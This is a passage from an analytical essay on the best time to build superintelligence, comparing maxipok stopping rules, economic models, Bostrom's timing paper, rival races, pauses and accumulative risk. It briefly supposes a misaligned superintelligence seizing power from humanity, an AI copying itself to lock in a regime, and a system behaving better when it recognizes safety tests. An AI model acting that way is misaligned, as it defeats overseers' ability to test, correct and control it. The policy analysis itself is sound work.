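Suppose that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and that the only question is when. The AI risk is the chance that building it causes an existential catastrophe, and safety research lowers this chance over time. Meanwhile, other dangers, such as engineered diseases, pose a background risk each year. A superintelligence that worked as intended would end that background risk.

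Each further year of waiting lowers the AI risk but adds a year of background risk. The stopping rule is therefore to wait as long as each year's fall in AI risk exceeds that year's background risk, and then to build.

In a hypothetical case, the risk from AI starts at 10 percent. The first year of waiting lowers it by one percentage point, and each further year lowers it by half as much as the year before. The background risk is 0.1 percentage points a year.

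| Years of waiting | AI risk | Background risk so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 9% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 8.25% | 0.3% | 8.55% |
| 4 | 8.13% | 0.4% | 8.53% |
| 5 | 8.06% | 0.5% | 8.56% |

Waiting a fourth year removes 0.125 percentage points of AI risk, slightly more than the background risk it adds. Waiting a fifth removes only about 0.06 points, which is less than it adds. A follower of maxipok therefore waits four years and builds at an AI risk of about 8 percent.

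Adding the two risks is a good approximation when both are small. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derived the exact rule: wait while the proportional rise in the chance of success exceeds the background risk. If a year's research cuts the AI risk from 50 to 49 percent, the chance of success rises from 50 to 51 percent, a proportional gain of 2 percent. Waiting is then worthwhile even with a background risk of 1.5 percent a year, although adding the risks would favour not waiting. Binder assumes that all good outcomes are about equally good and that nothing before them matters much, so the model is in effect an application of maxipok.

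Looking only one year ahead can also lead people to build too soon. Suppose researchers in the invented case will discover a method in the eighth year that halves the remaining AI risk. Waiting for it would lower the total risk to about 4.8 percent, but a developer who checked only the next year's progress would have built after four years.

A safe minimum standard of 1 percent, by contrast, rules out every date, because the AI risk in this case approaches 8 percent and never falls below it. Governments must refuse to build unless they use the cost exception. If they use it, the standard by itself gives them no reason to wait even one year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers developers who face both a limit on risk and a deadline. In this case they could not meet both, however late the deadline.

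The two rules would nearly agree if research removed a tenth of the remaining AI risk every year, with no lower limit on how far it could fall. Under Binder's rule, humanity would build after about 22 years, when the AI risk was just under 1 percent. The safe minimum standard would allow building at almost the same time. How long to wait therefore depends heavily on whether safety research keeps working or soon runs into diminishing returns, and nobody knows which to expect.

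### Other dangers and less careful rivals

A higher background risk is a reason to build sooner. In the invented case, a background risk of 0.6 percentage points a year would shorten the wait to one year, and 0.01 points would lengthen it to seven. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, supports a low estimate of this risk. It suggests that humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years on average if it faced only natural dangers, and perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as long with nuclear and biological weapons. These averages are all longer than the 1,000 years implied by a risk of 0.1 points a year.

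Background risk is a reason to hurry only to the extent that AI would remove it. If a superintelligence couldn't stop an engineered disease, building the AI sooner would give no protection against that disease. Growiec and Prettner add that AI might increase the danger by helping people design pathogens.

Rivals change the calculation more. Suppose that each year of waiting brings a 5 percent chance that a less careful developer builds first, at an AI risk of 20 percent. That adds about half a percentage point to the risk from each year's delay, and the careful developer should wait one year instead of four. If the chance that the rival builds first is above about 8 percent a year, the careful developer should build at once.

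Every developer can make this argument about the others. If two developers each believe the other is less careful, both may build immediately at a risk of 10 percent, even though an agreement to wait four years would have reduced the total risk to about 8.5 percent. Anyone who cites a rival as a reason to hurry therefore needs evidence that the rival is less careful.

The pressure to race could grow as AI improves. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, explains that a company one year behind stays one year behind while progress is steady, but that the first company whose AI systems start to improve themselves could pull ahead by the equivalent of many years. But Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would let people see the dangers in existing systems.

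Some decision-makers also care about a different background risk. Suppose a government believes it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, and that a superintelligence would protect it. If research cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, the government will build one once the AI risk is below about 9 percent, but humanity as a whole should wait until the risk is below 1 percent.

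Binder shows that sharing safety research could then be harmful. Suppose a careful project can build in two years at a risk of 1 percent, while the threatened government has a system with a risk of 12 percent, which is too high even for its own purposes. If the project publishes a technique that cuts the government's risk to 8 percent, the government builds at once. But if the government were going to build anyway, keeping the technique secret would be worse.

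A pause can also create risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, an exemption for national security might move the work into military programmes with less public oversight. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving in the meantime, so AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* similarly argues that a lab that waits has more computing power when it resumes, so it won't simply follow its old path later.

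Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use part of its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But the leaders are only a few months ahead, so they could not alone complete the four-year wait in the invented case.

### Refusing forever

A permanent ban on superintelligence would leave the background risk in place. At 0.1 percentage points a year, that risk adds up to more than 8.5 percent after about 89 years. A society that kept the ban for longer than that would have had a better chance of surviving if it had waited four years and then built superintelligence.

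Another reason for maxipok's followers to reject a permanent ban is that Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He wrote in 2013 that a technologically mature civilization could build superintelligent minds, so a permanent ban would amount to stagnation. Humanity could still avoid permanent stagnation after a 200-year ban if it survived the ban and then reached maturity.

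A temporary pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares the decision to launch with getting into cold water. A swimmer who has decided to go in can keep putting it off for another minute, and leaders might do the same each time a launch date arrives. Leaders who are neither old nor ill might also prefer to wait for decades, and so might their successors. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but he worries about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

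In the invented case, waiting four years lowers the total risk by only about 1.5 percentage points, so building immediately gives a higher probability of an OK outcome if there is more than about a 1.6 percent chance that the pause will never end. Supporters of a pause could reduce this chance by writing an end date into the agreement, but the pause would then end on that date even if the AI was still too dangerous.

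Whether a permanent ban should count as a failure is debatable. Bostrom's most cautious estimate of what humanity could lose, 10¹⁶ lives, assumed that people never leave the Earth. A civilization without superintelligence might still include many of those lives if it could control its other risks. Someone who finds that future well worth having can accept most of Bostrom's case for preventing extinction and still deny that refusing AI forever would be comparably bad.

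### Models that count growth and longer lives

Most economic models of the decision to build advanced AI count benefits that maxipok ignores. Growiec and Prettner compare never building transformative AI with building it. Such an AI could do every economically valuable task better than people. Consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without the AI and, in one of their main cases, by 30 percent with it. But the AI may be misaligned and kill everyone immediately. Their imaginary planner discounts future welfare at 3 percent a year.

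The result depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner prefers building AI to never building it at any risk below about 45 percent. If well-being has an upper limit, as it does with the degree of risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner accepts a risk of only about 1 in 100,000. People in the model are already close to that limit, so faster growth can add almost nothing to their well-being.

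These figures show how much risk is tolerable when the alternative is never to build, so they don't give the best date to build. In the invented case, the AI risk never falls below 8 percent. The first planner would rather accept that risk than never build, while the second would never build.

Even a planner who would gamble on AI rather than never have it may prefer to wait. Growiec and Prettner calculate that the first planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption growing at 30 percent a year would return to its starting level in about seven years. On the same assumptions, the planner should accept a delay of about eight years if it removed the whole risk.

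Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares humanity, which loses about 170,000 people every day, to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have a dangerous operation. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, letting people live about 1,400 years. Building superintelligence immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

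Bostrom then lets people wait for safety research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits, among others, for the version without discounting:

| Share of remaining AI risk removed each year | AI risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Build at once | Build at once | Build at once |
| 10% | Build at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

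Waiting to launch frontier AI is pointless if safety research is very slow, and the wait can be short if research is very fast, because the AI will soon be safe enough to launch. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent usually lengthens the best wait. For example, if the starting risk is 20 percent and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years.

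These waits are much shorter than the ones maxipok would recommend, mainly because a person is far more likely to die in a given year than a civilization is. If people have 40 years left on average, their yearly risk of death is about 2.5 percent. The next table applies the same kind of stopping rule to three background risks, assuming that AI risk starts at 20 percent and research removes a tenth of it every year.

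| What the decision-maker wants to avoid | Background risk per year | Wait | AI risk when they build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people alive now | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| Destruction of one threatened country | 1% | 8 years | 9% |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore does not apply maxipok, although Bostrom proposed the rule. He had planned to also analyse which timing minimizes existential risk, but left this out because the paper was already long. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader expected people to quote it as general support for speeding up AI. Bostrom apparently replied that he would not, overall, endorse the paper's way of judging outcomes, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

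In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström still reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Older people usually gain from an earlier launch in Bostrom's model, but Häggström, who is 58, is more worried that AI will kill him before he is 65.

One of Bostrom's findings probably does carry over to maxipok. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study that system and use its abilities in their research. A pause at that point would therefore remove more risk than an equally long one earlier. In some versions of his model, the best strategy is to reach that point faster in order to pause there. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A follower of maxipok could also move quickly and then pause, but for longer, unless moving quickly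 itself added too much risk.

He also finds that a fixed date is worse than a policy that responds to safety tests. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the overall risk is about 25 percent. If it fails each test with that same probability, five passes in a row reduce the overall risk to under 3 percent. But this assumes that the tests are independent and that the system doesn't behave better because it recognizes them.

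### Losses that fall short of catastrophe

Some losses of human control clearly count as existential catastrophes. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a misaligned superintelligence that takes power from humanity but keeps the species alive, as people have done with giant pandas. But maxipok gives no independent weight to preventing a regime from using AI to oppress a country for 50 years, or a company from permanently controlling a tenth of the world's resources and wasting them.

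Maxipok also differs from Bostrom's calculation for existing people in how it treats partial losses. That calculation treats a 97 percent chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Under maxipok, the 97 percent chance of extinction is far worse, because if 97 percent of people died, the remaining 240 million or so might recover and build a good future.

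AI could make partial losses permanent through lock-in. Human regimes change as their leaders die and successors reinterpret the rules. An AI system that enforced a constitution could store copies of itself in many places and check its current goals against its original ones. MacAskill and Assadi describe how a dictator who could at first rule for only ten years might use that time to secure another 20, and then obtain AI that could preserve the regime indefinitely.

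They suggest either delaying lock-in or improving it. Governments could delay it with international limits on the computing power used for AI or a temporary ban on claiming territory in space. They could improve it by ensuring that no single country or company dominates the institutions that govern advanced AI, and by encouraging wide moral debate, perhaps with AI's help, before anyone makes a permanent choice.

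These effects can change the best date. In the invented case, waiting six years instead of four adds about 0.1 points to the total risk. If two more years of debate made the surviving future 1 percent better, the gain would be worth about 0.9 points. Six years would then be better, though maxipok recommends four. But the extra time might instead help one government gain control of most of the world's AI chips, which would be a reason to build earlier. Nobody can estimate these effects well. MacAskill and Assadi's argument is therefore stronger for measures that spread power, which could help whenever AI arrives, than for any particular delay.

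### Risks that accumulate

The stopping rule also assumes that the AI risk comes from one launch. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of risk decisive and contrasts it with accumulative risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms weaken society until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her main scenario is a collapse in 2040 that no single AI system causes. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and targeted propaganda have destroyed trust in public information, and governments watch their citizens constantly. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official instructions, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

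Maxipok counts this outcome as a failure if the collapse is permanent, but the rule is hard to apply in time to prevent it. Suppose 1,000 separate uses of AI each add 0.005 percentage points to the chance of collapse. Together they add five points, yet the developer of any one of them could reasonably regard its effect as too small to measure. Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share information about harms that may combine, with central oversight of the most advanced AI.

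Accumulating harm also affects the value of a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes the hazard of each new step in capability from the hazard of remaining at the present level. A pause stops only the first. Suppose a month of research removes one-fiftieth of the risk that still lies ahead, while a month at the present level adds 0.05 percentage points of risk. A month's pause is worthwhile if 8 percent still lies ahead, because the research removes 0.16 points, but it does more harm than good if only 1 percent does, because the research then removes just 0.02. If Kasirzadeh is right, the present level may be more dangerous than it looks, and governments would need to restrict some existing uses of AI as well as new models.

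The weakest part of her argument is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. She replies to critics that the modern world is far more connected than earlier civilizations that fell, and points to how quickly covid disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could spread, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild. Bostrom thought that civilization would probably recover eventually even from a complete collapse after a nuclear war, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain what would prevent recovery.

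If people recovered after a century, the collapse would not count as a catastrophe under maxipok, however many had died. A safe minimum standard could still apply to the systems people depend on. For example, a government could require every electricity company to keep enough trained staff and manual controls to run its grid without AI.
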